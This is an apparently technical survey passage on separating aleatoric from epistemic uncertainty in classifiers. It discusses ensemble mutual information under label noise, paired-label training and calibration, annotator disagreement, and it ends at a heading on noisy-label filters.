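### What the members have to learn

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, counts incorrect labels as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. It says the aleatoric estimate should stay the same when an engineer retrains a model on the same data from different starting weights. This holds if each retrained model outputs η(x), the probability of the label. Random label flips then raise each model's entropy by the same amount and add nothing to the mutual information.

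At the other extreme, with single-neighbour classifiers, all of the uncertainty counts as epistemic. Each classifier copies one label with full confidence, so the average entropy is zero. A share η of them predict 1, so the total uncertainty is the entropy of η. For a clear picture with 10 per cent flips, the epistemic part is 0.47 bits, although the members share one concept and more of the same data would not reduce the score.

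Good calibration does not guarantee a correct split. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) shows that the average entropy of a calibrated model equals the true aleatoric uncertainty plus whatever information about the answer the model fails to extract from the input. Suppose a network cannot tell calves from young camels in side view, and such pictures are split evenly between the two. It can give each animal a probability of 0.5 on every picture and be perfectly calibrated. If every member of an ensemble has the same weakness and gives the same answer, the mutual information is zero. The split then counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even though the pictures contain the information needed to tell the animals apart. The paper therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that an ensemble can capture and a part that it cannot.

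### Ignorance or conflict?

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, checked the entropy split against properties that any sensible measure should have. One is that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest under complete ignorance, which they represent in a two-class task by spreading the members' probabilities evenly from 0 to 1. The mutual information, which is the epistemic part, is then only 0.28 bits, and the remaining 0.72 bits count as aleatoric. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the members give a probability of 0 and half give 1. Wimmer and colleagues object that this case is far from complete ignorance, because it treats the outcome as certain one way or the other. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance.

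This violation is acceptable to someone looking for rival concepts, since the desert cow should split the ensemble into two confident groups. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a general measure of missing knowledge. *JUCAL* similarly distinguishes members that confidently predict different classes from members that disagree about how noisy the input is, and advises users to treat both as high epistemic uncertainty.

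Another of the properties is that epistemic uncertainty should not change if all the predictions shift by the same amount. Mutual information fails this too. Two members that answer 0.4 and 0.6 score 0.03 bits, while two that answer 0.75 and 0.95 score 0.06. Later work gives a reason to accept the failure. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, derive an approximation for large samples, which in a two-class task is

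mutual information ≈ (variance of the predicted probability) / (2p(1 − p)),

in nats, where p is the true probability of label 1. The same spread counts for more when the outcome is nearly certain, because better knowledge could then remove more of the uncertainty. This favours clear pictures over blurred ones, which suits a search for rival concepts.

Spreading predictions around a fixed average can only raise mutual information, because entropy is concave and the spread therefore lowers the members' mean entropy. Wimmer and colleagues also mistakenly state that mutual information can fall in this case. Their example doesn't keep the average fixed but moves it from 0.7 to 0.5.

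Their objection to the aleatoric part is harder to answer. The aleatoric part is the entropy averaged over the learner's own beliefs about the label probabilities, and when those beliefs are wrong, nobody can tell from the number how far off it is. The two parts also add up to at most 1 bit in a two-class task, so when the average entropy is high, the mutual information must be low. This is why heavy label noise nearly erased the signal from the desert cow.

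Wimmer and colleagues then added noise to real and artificial data. In an artificial task with two features and four classes, they randomly changed the labels of 1 to 75 per cent of the examples. Average entropy, the aleatoric part, rose in both a random forest and an ensemble of ten small neural networks. Mutual information, the epistemic part, rose slightly in the forest and stayed close to zero in the networks. When they made the classes overlap by moving them closer together, both parts again changed in the forest, while almost only the aleatoric part changed in the networks.

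They also shrank pictures of handwritten digits to about 3 by 3 pixels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average entropy of ten separately trained networks rose from 0.005 to 0.53, but their mutual information rose only from 0.003 to 0.012. With the Laplace approximation, which trains one network and then samples weights around its solution, mutual information rose from 0.06 to 0.31. The same loss of detail therefore looked mainly aleatoric with the separately trained networks and substantially epistemic with the Laplace approximation.

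Wimmer and colleagues find the low scores suspicious, because noisier data should make a learner somewhat more uncertain about where the class boundaries lie. The low scores are useful for telling noise from rival concepts, but they came from training that left little opportunity to memorise. The small networks had ten hidden units and fewer than a hundred weights for 6,000 examples, and training on the digits stopped once performance on held-out data no longer improved.

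### Two estimates in nearly the same order

Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be reliable when averaged over a test set but unreliable for individual inputs. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) computed both estimates for ImageNet images with twelve methods. The rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve. A correlation of 1 would mean that both estimates ranked the images in exactly the same order, so the second would add nothing to the first.

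Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are less common in ImageNet than clear ones, so a network has seen fewer examples like them and should know less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing the spread of annotators' labels with the networks' epistemic scores, and found correlations of at most 0.45. They attribute the rest to the decomposition. Their estimate is rough because it uses the kind of epistemic score whose reliability is in question.

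A pair of scores from different methods was much less correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.15. The pair consisted of the uncertainty of an ordinary network and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. The low correlation shows that two scores can carry different information. However, Mucsányi and colleagues had trained the distance score to recognise the same corruptions, at the same strength, as their test images contained, and its advantage vanished when the corruptions became slightly stronger. A large distance also doesn't imply that an image contains conflicting evidence. A picture of a cow in a red blanket on grass may lie far from every training image, even though the animal and the background are both evidence for the same answer.

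De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reply that correlation between the two estimates does not prove that a method has failed. If the true uncertainties are correlated in a dataset, perfect estimates of them will be correlated too. They also point out that the usual check tests only whether each estimate rises with its own cause, so a method could pass by using the total uncertainty for both estimates. They propose changing one cause at a time and checking that the estimate for the other cause doesn't change, a property they call orthogonality.

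The reply's logic is correct, but it leaves the question to a better experiment and does not explain why correlations that should be about 0.45 were 0.78 or more.

### Changing only the labels

De Jong and colleagues shuffled a growing share of the training labels, from none to all in steps of 10 per cent, without changing the pictures. This should raise the aleatoric estimate and leave the epistemic one roughly level. They compared mutual information with a method called Gaussian logits, in which each network outputs a mean and a variance for every logit, the class score before it is converted to a probability. The average variance gives the aleatoric estimate, and the variation of the means between networks gives the epistemic one.

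In ten-network ensembles on CIFAR-10, mutual information stayed roughly level as label noise increased, then fell when all the labels were random because there was nothing left to learn. Its correlation with the loss of accuracy was 0.31. The epistemic estimate from Gaussian logits rose with the noise (correlation 0.996), so it could not separate the causes.

Mutual information did less well on the other datasets. The correlation was 0.56 for small pictures of clothing, 0.70 for a table of wine measurements and 0.93 for recordings of brain activity. A correlation shows how steadily two quantities move together, not how far, so a tiny but regular increase can produce 0.93, and a rise followed by a fall can produce a value near zero. De Jong and colleagues report 0.015 for an ImageNet ensemble, for example, but from only four noise levels and a single run.

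They also ran the opposite experiment, varying the amount of training data from 1 to 100 per cent of the full set. The aleatoric estimate should have stayed the same, but on CIFAR-10 the ensemble's average entropy rose as the data grew, perhaps because networks trained on few examples memorise them and become overconfident. A low average entropy is therefore weak evidence that an input is free of noise.

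Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, found that the result depends heavily on how a network is trained. They divide mutual information among the classes, giving class k the share

Cₖ = (variance of pₖ) / (2 × mean of pₖ),

where pₖ is the probability of class k and the variance is taken over the members. In a task with many classes, these shares show which labels are in dispute. In their study of eye photographs, two kinds of error had almost the same mutual information but different class shares. With only two classes the shares add little, since any probability that one class loses goes to the other.

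To test the effect of noise, they replaced 10 to 50 per cent of the training labels with random ones and scored clean test images. They then divided the relative change in the epistemic estimate by the relative change in the aleatoric one. A ratio of 0 means no leakage, and 1 means both estimates changed by the same percentage. When they trained the whole network on the noisy task, the ratio for mutual information never exceeded 0.04 with their main method, and it averaged about 0.1 with two other methods on pictures of clothing. When they froze a network pretrained on other images and trained only a new final part, the main method's ratio was between 0.74 and 1.83. The class shares followed the same pattern. The published ratios are absolute values, so they don't show whether the noise raised or lowered the epistemic estimate.

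De Jong and colleagues saw a similar deterioration when they fine-tuned three networks from one set of pretrained weights. Both correlations that should have been close to zero exceeded 0.9, and the epistemic estimates were very small. Toure and Stephens suggest that the high correlations in the 2024 benchmark are partly due to its use of pretrained networks, which is plausible for ImageNet. The problem also matters in practice because engineers often start from a pretrained network to save time and data.

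In *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) added label noise to only two classes of CIFAR-10, swapping up to half of the cat and dog labels. They trained ensembles for 50 epochs without early stopping. As the swaps increased, accuracy fell and average entropy rose, while mutual information stayed about constant, dipping slightly at the highest noise levels. This agrees with the label-shuffling result. However, if the averages cover all ten classes, they would dilute any change limited to cats and dogs.

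At every noise level, the images with high average entropy also tended to have high mutual information. Aldomà and colleagues conclude that this coupling is built into the estimates and is not caused by label noise. Their experiment supports both sides of the dispute, because adding noise did not raise the average epistemic score, but a user who ranked the images by that score would still have found many aleatorically uncertain ones near the top. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence concerns whole datasets and does not guarantee good behaviour on single inputs. A detector that sends images to a person one at a time needs the scores to be reliable for each image.

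Label noise in some classes can also raise uncertainty in others. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) swapped labels between two classes of DNA sequence. Even at a noise rate of 15 per cent, uncertainty in those classes rose at least sixteenfold with every method. In the classes whose labels were left alone, the ensemble's uncertainty rose about fivefold at the lowest noise rate and twelvefold at the highest. Whether that rise was aleatoric or epistemic, a user could not infer from it that a class's own labels were bad.

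### Tests on language models

The split is harder to compute for large language models. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) says mutual information has no tractable estimator for models of that size and uses a variance-based approximation instead. The results below therefore concern substitutes for the ensemble score and test the general idea more than the formula.

The most direct test is *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which compared questions that have one right answer with ambiguous questions that have several. It concludes that the usual uncertainty scores do not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, even in combination. A separate classifier trained to recognise ambiguous questions added useful information. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026)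 gave a text classifier a separate output for aleatoric uncertainty. Removing that output lowered the correlation between the aleatoric estimate and its reference values from 0.785 to 0.356 but did not affect the epistemic estimate. In both studies, the information about ambiguity came from extra training rather than from ensemble disagreement.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for answers with low aleatoric scores. Among these, the wrong answers had higher epistemic scores than the right ones, even in the lowest 5 per cent of aleatoric scores. The difference shrank as aleatoric scores rose. Confident disagreement therefore helps identify wrong answers when aleatoric uncertainty is low, as with the desert cow in a clean dataset.

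Sometimes noise raises the epistemic score for a good reason. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) tested models that must infer an arithmetic rule from examples in the prompt. When some examples had random answers, both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates rose. The paper treats this as a sign that results on separating the two may not apply to learning from a prompt. A simpler explanation is that one clean example can eliminate a wrong rule, while an example that may be false only makes the rule less likely, so more rules remain plausible. Label noise can keep a background classifier plausible in the same way, and a resulting rise in the epistemic score would be correct.

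### Why noise can raise disagreement but not mutual information

Earlier calculations showed that noise makes classifiers disagree more, yet in several of these experiments it left mutual information almost level. Much of the conflict disappears once votes and probabilities are kept apart. Suppose that each member estimates η(x) from its own n labels. The variance of the estimate is η(1 − η)/n, which grows as η approaches one half. Jain and Bates's approximation divides this variance by 2η(1 − η), and the noise cancels:

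mutual information ≈ 1/(2n) nats, or about 0.72/n bits.

The votes follow a different pattern, because each vote depends on whether the member's estimate is above or below one half. The next table compares members that report the share of "camel" labels among 25 neighbours with members that copy the label of a single neighbour.

| Label probability η(x) | Votes differ, 25 neighbours | Mutual information, 25 neighbours | Mutual information, one neighbour |
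|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | under 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | under 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 26% | 0.03 | 0.97 |

*Mutual information in bits, for a large ensemble whose members have independent samples.*

As η falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the share of split votes among the 25-neighbour members rises from almost zero to a quarter, but their mutual information does not change. Among the members that memorise, mutual information rises steeply over the same range. Counting votes and averaging probabilities can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same ensemble, both of which can be correct.

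The results also depend on which images are used and on the stage of training. Shwartz and colleagues found that networks disagree on mislabelled training examples partway through training. Once every network has confidently fitted every label, both the aleatoric and epistemic parts are close to zero on the training set, even for the cow recorded as a camel. The label-noise experiments of Toure and Stephens used clean test images instead. A memorised wrong label can affect the prediction for a test image only if the network treats that image as similar to the mislabelled example, and such cases may barely change an average over thousands of images.

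How long the networks are trained also matters. Wimmer and colleagues stopped their image networks early. De Jong and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, but with small networks and dropout, which makes memorising harder. Nakkiran and Bansal, who found that networks reproduce label noise on new pictures, trained theirs until they fitted every label. The missing experiment would use networks like Nakkiran and Bansal's and measure mutual information at each epoch, separately on training and test pictures. If the single-neighbour calculation is a fair guide, mutual information on test pictures should stay low at first and rise as the networks memorise.

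Until someone runs that experiment, it is safest to assume that mutual information resists label noise when the members are trained from scratch on the task and have not memorised their labels. An engineer can check the second condition by comparing the members' confidence with their accuracy on held-out source data. Members that are 99 per cent confident but right only 80 per cent of the time, for example, have not learned the label probabilities, and their mutual information will include label noise. None of these experiments included heads trained to disagree, as in DivDis, whose objective can reward confident predictions on noisy inputs.

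### What a correct epistemic score leaves open

An ensemble that passes all of these tests might give a picture a mutual information of 0.92 bits, with half its members outputting a probability of 0.99 and half 0.01. The picture may show a cow in the desert. It may also show a calf, if the source data contain very few calves and the members generalized differently from those few. More pictures from the same farms would resolve the disagreement about the calf but not about the desert cow, and only the desert cow requires a decision about what the labels mean.

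Part of the score may reflect neither cause. Jain and Bates trained ensembles on resampled versions of four datasets and split the mutual information into a part due to random seeds and a part due to the choice of examples. The seed part was larger on all four. On CIFAR-10 the part due to the choice of examples averaged 11 per cent of the seed part, and on a set of 900 skin photographs it was 66 per cent. An ordinary ensemble varies only the seed, so it mostly measures how much the outcome of training depends on chance. Chance can affect which concept a network learns, but it also has many effects unrelated to concepts.

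Their theory does suggest a way to separate a shortage of data from concept ambiguity. Mutual information should shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, provided that the model can represent the truth and the data single out one best setting of its parameters. The cow and camel pictures violate the second condition because a model can classify them by either the animal or the background. An engineer could train one ensemble on a quarter of the source data and another on all of it, then compare their mutual information on the same pictures. With all the data, the score for the calf should fall to roughly a quarter of its earlier value, while the score for the desert cow should stay high as long as some members use the animal and others the background.

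This comparison is an inference from the theorem, and Jain and Bates caution that the theorem's conditions are doubtful for neural networks. The comparison would be even less useful with members trained to disagree. The source loss is an average, so heads that contradict each other on calves add as little to it with a million pictures as with a thousand, if calves are equally rare in both. The comparison also cannot find a concept that no member has learned because, according to Aldomà and colleagues, the score reflects disagreement among the hypotheses in the ensemble, not ignorance about missing ones.

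Even when the ensemble members have learned different concepts, mutual information measures their disagreement on each picture separately. It therefore doesn't show whether the members that classify one desert cow as a camel do the same for all the other desert cows. Their joint predictions over many pictures would show this.

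## What do several labels for the same input add?

Two people who independently label a blurred photograph will often disagree, but they will nearly always agree on a photograph of a cow in a desert. A second label therefore provides evidence about the input, and this evidence does not depend on what the ensemble's members have learned. Most datasets have only one label per input, and single labels cannot provide this evidence without further assumptions.

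### Fair coins and fixed coins

Suppose a classifier gives "heads" a probability of 0.5 for every coin in a large bag. The coins may all be fair, or half may always land heads and the other half always tails, and the classifier cannot tell which are which. In both cases, if someone tosses each coin once, about half the tosses come up heads, so the classifier is well calibrated and the results look the same.

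Tossing each coin twice settles the matter. A fair coin lands heads both times with probability 0.25, while half of the fixed coins do so every time. In general, if η is a coin's probability of heads, two independent tosses both give heads with probability η². Writing 1 for heads and averaging over the coins gives

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[η²] − (E[η])² = Var(η).

The covariance is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the fair coins and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the fixed ones. It measures how much the true probabilities vary among coins that the classifier treats alike.

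Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. A model gives a 50 per cent chance that a patient's bone needs a cast. The X-ray may be truly ambiguous, or clear to a doctor but not to the model. If one doctor labels each such scan, the labels split evenly in both cases. If a second doctor also labels each scan independently, the two labels differ on half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear ones.

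*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) expresses this as a sum. If m is the average label probability in a group of inputs that receive the same prediction, then

m(1 − m) = E[η(1 − η)] + Var(η).

The left side is the total uncertainty, and the terms on the right are its aleatoric and epistemic parts. Single labels determine only the total, but paired labels also determine each part, because two labels for the same input differ with probability 2η(1 − η) and their covariance over the group is Var(η).

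### Predicting labels in pairs

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a training method. A student who does not know an answer can improve a guess by looking at a neighbour's paper, while an expert gains nothing by looking. Johnson and colleagues therefore train a network to predict two people's labels for the same input, and measure how far knowing one label changes its prediction of the other. Their estimate of the epistemic variance for label y is

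V(y) = p(y) · [p(y | y) − p(y)],

where p(y | y) is the predicted probability that the second label is y if the first one is.

For a blurred photograph, one person's choice of "camel" does not help predict the next person's choice, so V is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. If the network instead cannot tell calves from young camels in side view, one label identifies the animal, and V is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. Once the network is trained, nobody has to label the new picture, because the formula uses only the network's predictions.

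These estimates are correct if the network is calibrated on pairs. Second-order calibration requires ordinary calibration and a predicted variance equal to the actual variance of the label probabilities among inputs that the model groups together. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is second-order calibrated if and only if it is calibrated on pairs. The proof follows the coin calculation. Two people's labels are independent once the input is fixed, so a model calibrated on pairs must give the pair (1, 1) a probability equal to the average of η² over the inputs it groups together. Subtracting the square of the average η gives the variance. Conversely, the average and the covariance are enough to reconstruct the probability of every pair.

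A calibrated pair model also limits how wrong its own predictions can be. For any β between 0 and 1,

P( |p − η| ≥ √(V/β) ) ≤ β.

If V is 0.001, for example, at least 95 per cent of such inputs have a true label probability within 0.14 of the prediction. This holds for the group as a whole, so any particular picture may be an exception.

Paired labels can also test a model that was trained on single labels. If the model predicts p for input x, then

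E[(Y₁ − p)(Y₂ − p) | x] = (η(x) − p)²,

again because the two labels are independent. Averaging this product over a set of inputs that people have labelled twice gives the model's mean squared distance from the true label probabilities, although nobody knows those probabilities. Johnson and colleagues use the product to correct badly calibrated variance estimates in two-class tasks. An engineer could use it to check whether the members of an ensemble differ by as much as they are wrong.

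### Ensembles and pair models on CIFAR-10H

Johnson and colleagues made a similar comparison on CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty votes per picture, enough to give a good estimate of the true label probabilities. They first trained every model on CIFAR-10N, which has labels from three people for each CIFAR-10 training picture. They then trained the models further on half of CIFAR-10H and tested them on the other half. The pair models learned to predict two randomly chosen votes together, while the other models were given the same two votes as separate examples. Johnson and colleagues also made a harder version of the task by adding classes and scrambling the pixels in the middle of each picture.

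| Method | Predicted variance | Actual squared error | Predicted variance, harder task | Actual squared error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP, its own variance estimate | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Ordinary network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

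*Averages over test pictures and training runs, summed over classes.*

The disagreement among the ensemble's members was about a quarter of what it should have been, given their errors. On the harder task the errors nearly tripled, but the members agreed as closely as before. The most informative comparison is between the two versions of SNGP, a type of network that provides its own variance estimate. The two had the same basic design and accuracy, but training on pairs raised the predicted variance from a tenth of the actual error to almost exactly the right value. Johnson and colleagues also measured the gap between predicted variance and squared error within groups of similar predictions. It was 0.039 for the ensemble, 0.018 for the ordinary network trained on pairs and 0.009 for SNGP trained on pairs.

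A model can therefore be accurate and still estimate its epistemic uncertainty poorly. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a general test of whether a model's reported epistemic uncertainty matches the spread of its predictions around the truth. It also finds large differences between methods that predict about equally well.

### More than two labels

Two labels per picture are enough to estimate the average and variance of the label probabilities in a group, but not their full distribution. Suppose every picture in group A is somewhat blurred, half with η = 0.25 and half with η = 0.75. In group B, three quarters of the pictures have η = 0.5, and the rest are clear pictures that the model can't classify, half of them cows and half camels. Both groups have an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.0625, so paired labels have the same distribution in both. Three labels per picture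 don't distinguish the groups either, and four barely do, since all four are "camel" for 16.0 per cent of group A and 17.2 per cent of group B.

Ahdritz and colleagues call a model higher-order calibrated if its predicted distribution of label probabilities matches the real one across all inputs that receive the same prediction. For such a model, the aleatoric part of the entropy split equals the true label entropy averaged over those inputs, and the epistemic part equals the average divergence of their label distributions from the group's mean. The proof makes no assumptions about the data, but these equalities describe the group and may not hold for an individual picture.

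Reaching this standard exactly would take unlimited labels per input. With k labels, the remaining error is at most the number of classes divided by 2√k, so halving this bound takes four times as many labels. Two labels per input are enough if Brier entropy, 4η(1 − η), replaces the usual entropy. Groups A and B both score 0.75 on this measure. Their usual entropies differ, at 0.81 bits for A and 0.75 bits for B, but two labels per input are not enough to detect that difference.

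The number of inputs needed also grows with k, because more combinations of labels become possible. If order is ignored, two classes allow only k + 1 combinations, while ten classes allow 55 combinations of two labels, 2,002 of five and 92,378 of ten. According to the formula of Ahdritz and colleagues, estimating the distribution of these combinations within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence requires about 1,000 inputs per group with two labels and two classes. With ten classes, it requires about 8,200 inputs per group with two labels and 278,000 with five.

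In practice, far fewer labels were enough. Ahdritz and colleagues trained a network on single labels, sorted 5,000 CIFAR-10H pictures into 100 groups by its predictions, and replaced the prediction for each group with the label combinations observed in that group. The average error of the aleatoric estimate was 0.501 with one label per picture, 0.307 with two, 0.158 with five, 0.088 with ten and 0.026 with fifty. An eight-member ensemble had an error of 0.308, about the same as with two labels.

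The order of these results is more trustworthy than their absolute size. A single label always gives an aleatoric estimate of zero, so its average error should equal the average label entropy, but the reported error differs from the 0.17 that Ahdritz and colleagues give for that entropy.

Their procedure has the practical advantage that only the pictures used for the correction need repeated labels. On the facial-expression dataset FER+, with four labels per face, it also had a lower error (0.139) than a network trained on sets of labels from the start (0.355).

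### Copied labels

Entering the same label twice does not replace a second, independent label. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) proves this while extending the pair method to regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. If the two measurements for each input are independent, the covariance of a calibrated model's two outputs equals the epistemic variance. If the second measurement is a copy of the first, the covariance equals the total variance. Similarly, if a single toss of a fair coin is recorded twice, the record shows two heads half the time, just as it would for a bag of fixed coins.

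Foglia and colleagues showed this on an artificial curve with noise concentrated around zero. A network trained on two real measurements per input had high covariance only outside the range of its training data. When they trained it on duplicated measurements, the covariance peaked at zero.

Partial copying causes a smaller error of the same kind. Suppose that the second annotator copies the first with probability c, perhaps because the labelling software displays earlier answers, and otherwise judges independently. The covariance for a picture with label probability η is then

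c · η(1 − η),

when it should be zero. With coin-flip pictures and copying in a fifth of cases, it is 0.05, and a pair model would count a fifth of the noise as missing knowledge. Two annotators who both see the same suggestion from a classifier can create the same problem without looking at each other's work.

Independence is hard to achieve even with instruments. Foglia and colleagues got their pairs by sampling one ten-second recording twice in a wind-tunnel experiment, and by cutting each recording in half in a drone-noise experiment. If a sensor drifted between recordings, both members of a pair would share the error.

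### Learning ambiguity from annotators' votes

Some systems learn to predict how much people will disagree, so that new inputs don't each need several labels. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* applies this idea to restaurant reviews. Five heads predict what a review says about food, service, ambience and noise, and the variance between them is the epistemic estimate. A separate aleatoric output learns from annotators' labels. The correlations reported earlier, 0.785 with this output and 0.356 without it, were with the share of annotators who answered "unknown". An intermediate version, which learned how noisy the labels were without using annotators' votes, reached 0.523.

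The paper concludes that ensemble disagreement alone cannot recover human disagreement. The ablation supports this, but the 0.785 result makes the method look better than it is, because the output was trained to predict the kind of information that the test measured. A high share of "unknown" labels is also different from disagreement, since every annotator may answer "unknown" if a review does not mention noise. The correlation was highest for noise, at 0.83, and about three quarters of the noise labels were "unknown". The output may partly reflect which topics a review leaves out.

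A related system avoids this second problem by learning the entropy of the annotators' votes. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, train separate outputs for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, with no trainable parameters shared between them. On the restaurant reviews, the aleatoric output's correlation with vote entropy was 0.74, against 0.41 for ordinary ensembles. On two sets of questions whose ambiguity other researchers had estimated from a text corpus, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.42, against 0.25 and 0.21 for ensembles.

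The main results also depend on a penalty that pushes the epistemic and aleatoric estimates apart. Without it, a series of runs on the restaurant reviews gave a correlation with vote entropy of only about 0.36, below the ensembles' 0.41. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that separate outputs can be uncorrelated without measuring what their names suggest.

### Labelling disputed target inputs twice

Neither pair training nor learned ambiguity can find a rival concept that fits the source data as well as the intended one. Two people who label a cow on grass will both choose "cow", and two who label a camel on sand will both choose "camel", so a classifier that sorts by animal and one that sorts by background predict all of these pairs perfectly. Given a cow in a desert, a pair model that relies on the background will confidently predict two "camel" labels and estimate its epistemic variance as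 zero. The theorems allow this because they apply only to inputs like those on which the model is calibrated. Foglia and colleagues note that their method has no guarantees outside the training distribution.

Repeated labels are more useful on the target inputs about which the heads disagree. If each head represents a possible truth, the ensemble predicts that two labels for the same picture will differ with a probability equal to the average of 2p(1 − p) over the heads, where p is the probability a head gives to one of the two classes. Two heads that give a desert cow probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 imply that annotators will differ 2 per cent of the time. Two heads that have memorised noise and give a blurred photograph 0.95 and 0.05 imply 9.5 per cent, but the annotators will differ about half the time. Repeated labels therefore clearly distinguish the two pictures, even though their mutual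 information scores are similar.

DivDis uses sixteen labels by default, enough to label eight disputed pictures twice. If the labels are coin flips, the chance that at most one of the eight pairs differs is 9/256, or 3.5 per cent. If the pictures are clear and each annotator errs 5 per cent of the time, the chance is 83 per cent. Judging a single picture takes more than two labels, because two coin flips match half the time. Five matching labels are stronger evidence, since five coin flips all match only 6 per cent of the time.

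Labelling sixteen different pictures once each can sometimes show whether the labels are random, without any repeated labels. If the two heads disagree on every picture and one of them matches nearly all the labels, the labels cannot be random. Repeated labels help most when each head matches about half of the labels. The labels may then be random, or they may follow a third concept that neither head has learned. Two people labelling the same pictures would differ on about half of them if the labels are random, but on very few if a third concept determines the labels. It therefore makes sense to label different pictures first and to repeat some of them only if neither head matches clearly more labels than the other.

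Matching labels can show that a target picture is clear, but they do not explain why the heads disagree about it. The heads may have learned rival concepts, but labels can also match when the disagreement has another cause. For example, the heads may disagree about a calf because the source data contain few calves, or about a clear cow because it resembles a mislabelled source picture and only one head memorised the mistake.

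| Disputed target picture | Labels from two people | Labels from one person at different times |
|---|---|---|
| Cow in the desert | Nearly always match | Nearly always match |
| Calf, rare in the source data | Nearly always match | Nearly always match |
| Clear cow that resembles a mislabelled source picture | Nearly always match | Nearly always match |
| Blurred photograph | Differ about half the time | Often differ |
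| Alpaca, with annotators split between two definitions | Differ about half the time | Match |

### Annotators with different concepts

The ordinary pair method fails on the alpaca. If half of the annotators go by zoological family and half by humps, two people chosen at random give independent labels with η = 0.5. The covariance is zero, as it is for a blurred photograph, so a pair model counts all of the disagreement as aleatoric. If the same person gives both labels on different occasions, the labels match and the covariance is 0.25.

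Johnson and colleagues make a similar choice in a game where players cross a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The expert players always see the patch, but the model sees it only half the time. Both demonstrations in each training pair have the patch in the same place, so when the patch is hidden from the model, one expert's route helps to predict the other's. The model can then detect that it lacks information, and a rule based on the pair predictions rejects routes across the lake. If the patch had been placed at random for each demonstration, the variation between routes would have looked like noise. A pair method therefore treats uncertainty about whatever the two responses share as missing knowledge, which includes the annotator's definition of "camel" when both labels come from one person.

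For this reason, a detector's user would benefit from collecting both pairs of labels from different people and pairs from the same person. As in the earlier test with ten alpacas, labels that differ between people but not within a person suggest different definitions, though personal habits can produce the same pattern. An annotator may also remember the earlier answer, so it would help to wait before asking again and to add a few new pictures of the same kind.

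A habit shared by all the annotators is harder to detect. If everyone chooses "cow" when unsure, blurred photographs will receive matching labels and seem unambiguous. If the whole team has misread the guidelines on alpacas, its labels will be consistent but wrong under the intended concept. More labels from the same team would only strengthen the false impression, so someone outside the team has to check a sample.

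### Which annotators to pay for

Labelling every picture twice halves the number of different pictures that a fixed budget can cover. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that some outcomes, such as the course of a patient's illness, can't be repeated.

The quality of the annotators matters as well as their number. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026) trained one ensemble on ordinary labels to estimate epistemic uncertainty and another on experts' votes to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. They judged the combined score by how well it ranked the model's mistakes first for human review, which does not test whether each estimate is correct on its own.

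Khalin and colleagues found that six experts' combined votes on images of blood tests scored much better than an average expert's. But the three most accurate experts together scored better than all six, and all six scored only slightly better than the single best expert. The researchers ranked the experts by their accuracy on the whole dataset, so a hospital that had to choose its experts in advance might gain less from being selective.

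They also compared a model's predicted votes with experts' actual votes. On the blood tests, the predicted votes were slightly more useful. On medical research questions, only two experts had answered and the training set had 450 examples. There, compared with an ordinary ensemble, predicted votes reduced the shortfall from a perfect ranking by 9 per cent, while the experts' actual votes on the test questions reduced it by 40 per cent. The two experts had given opposite answers, one "yes" and one "no", to 16 per cent of those questions. With so few training examples, asking people again about the disputed inputs was far more informative than predicting their answers with a model.

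## Does cleaning the labels first solve the problem?

Mislabels can make ensemble members disagree, and noisy-label filters are meant to remove them before training. These filters work fairly well when the mistakes are random and less well when real annotators made them. They also flag some correct labels on unusual pictures, which may be the most valuable pictures in a search for rival concepts. For example, a picture of a cow on sand, correctly labelled "cow", is evidence against the background concept, but a filter whose network relies on the background will flag the label as a mistake.

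### How filters find wrong labels

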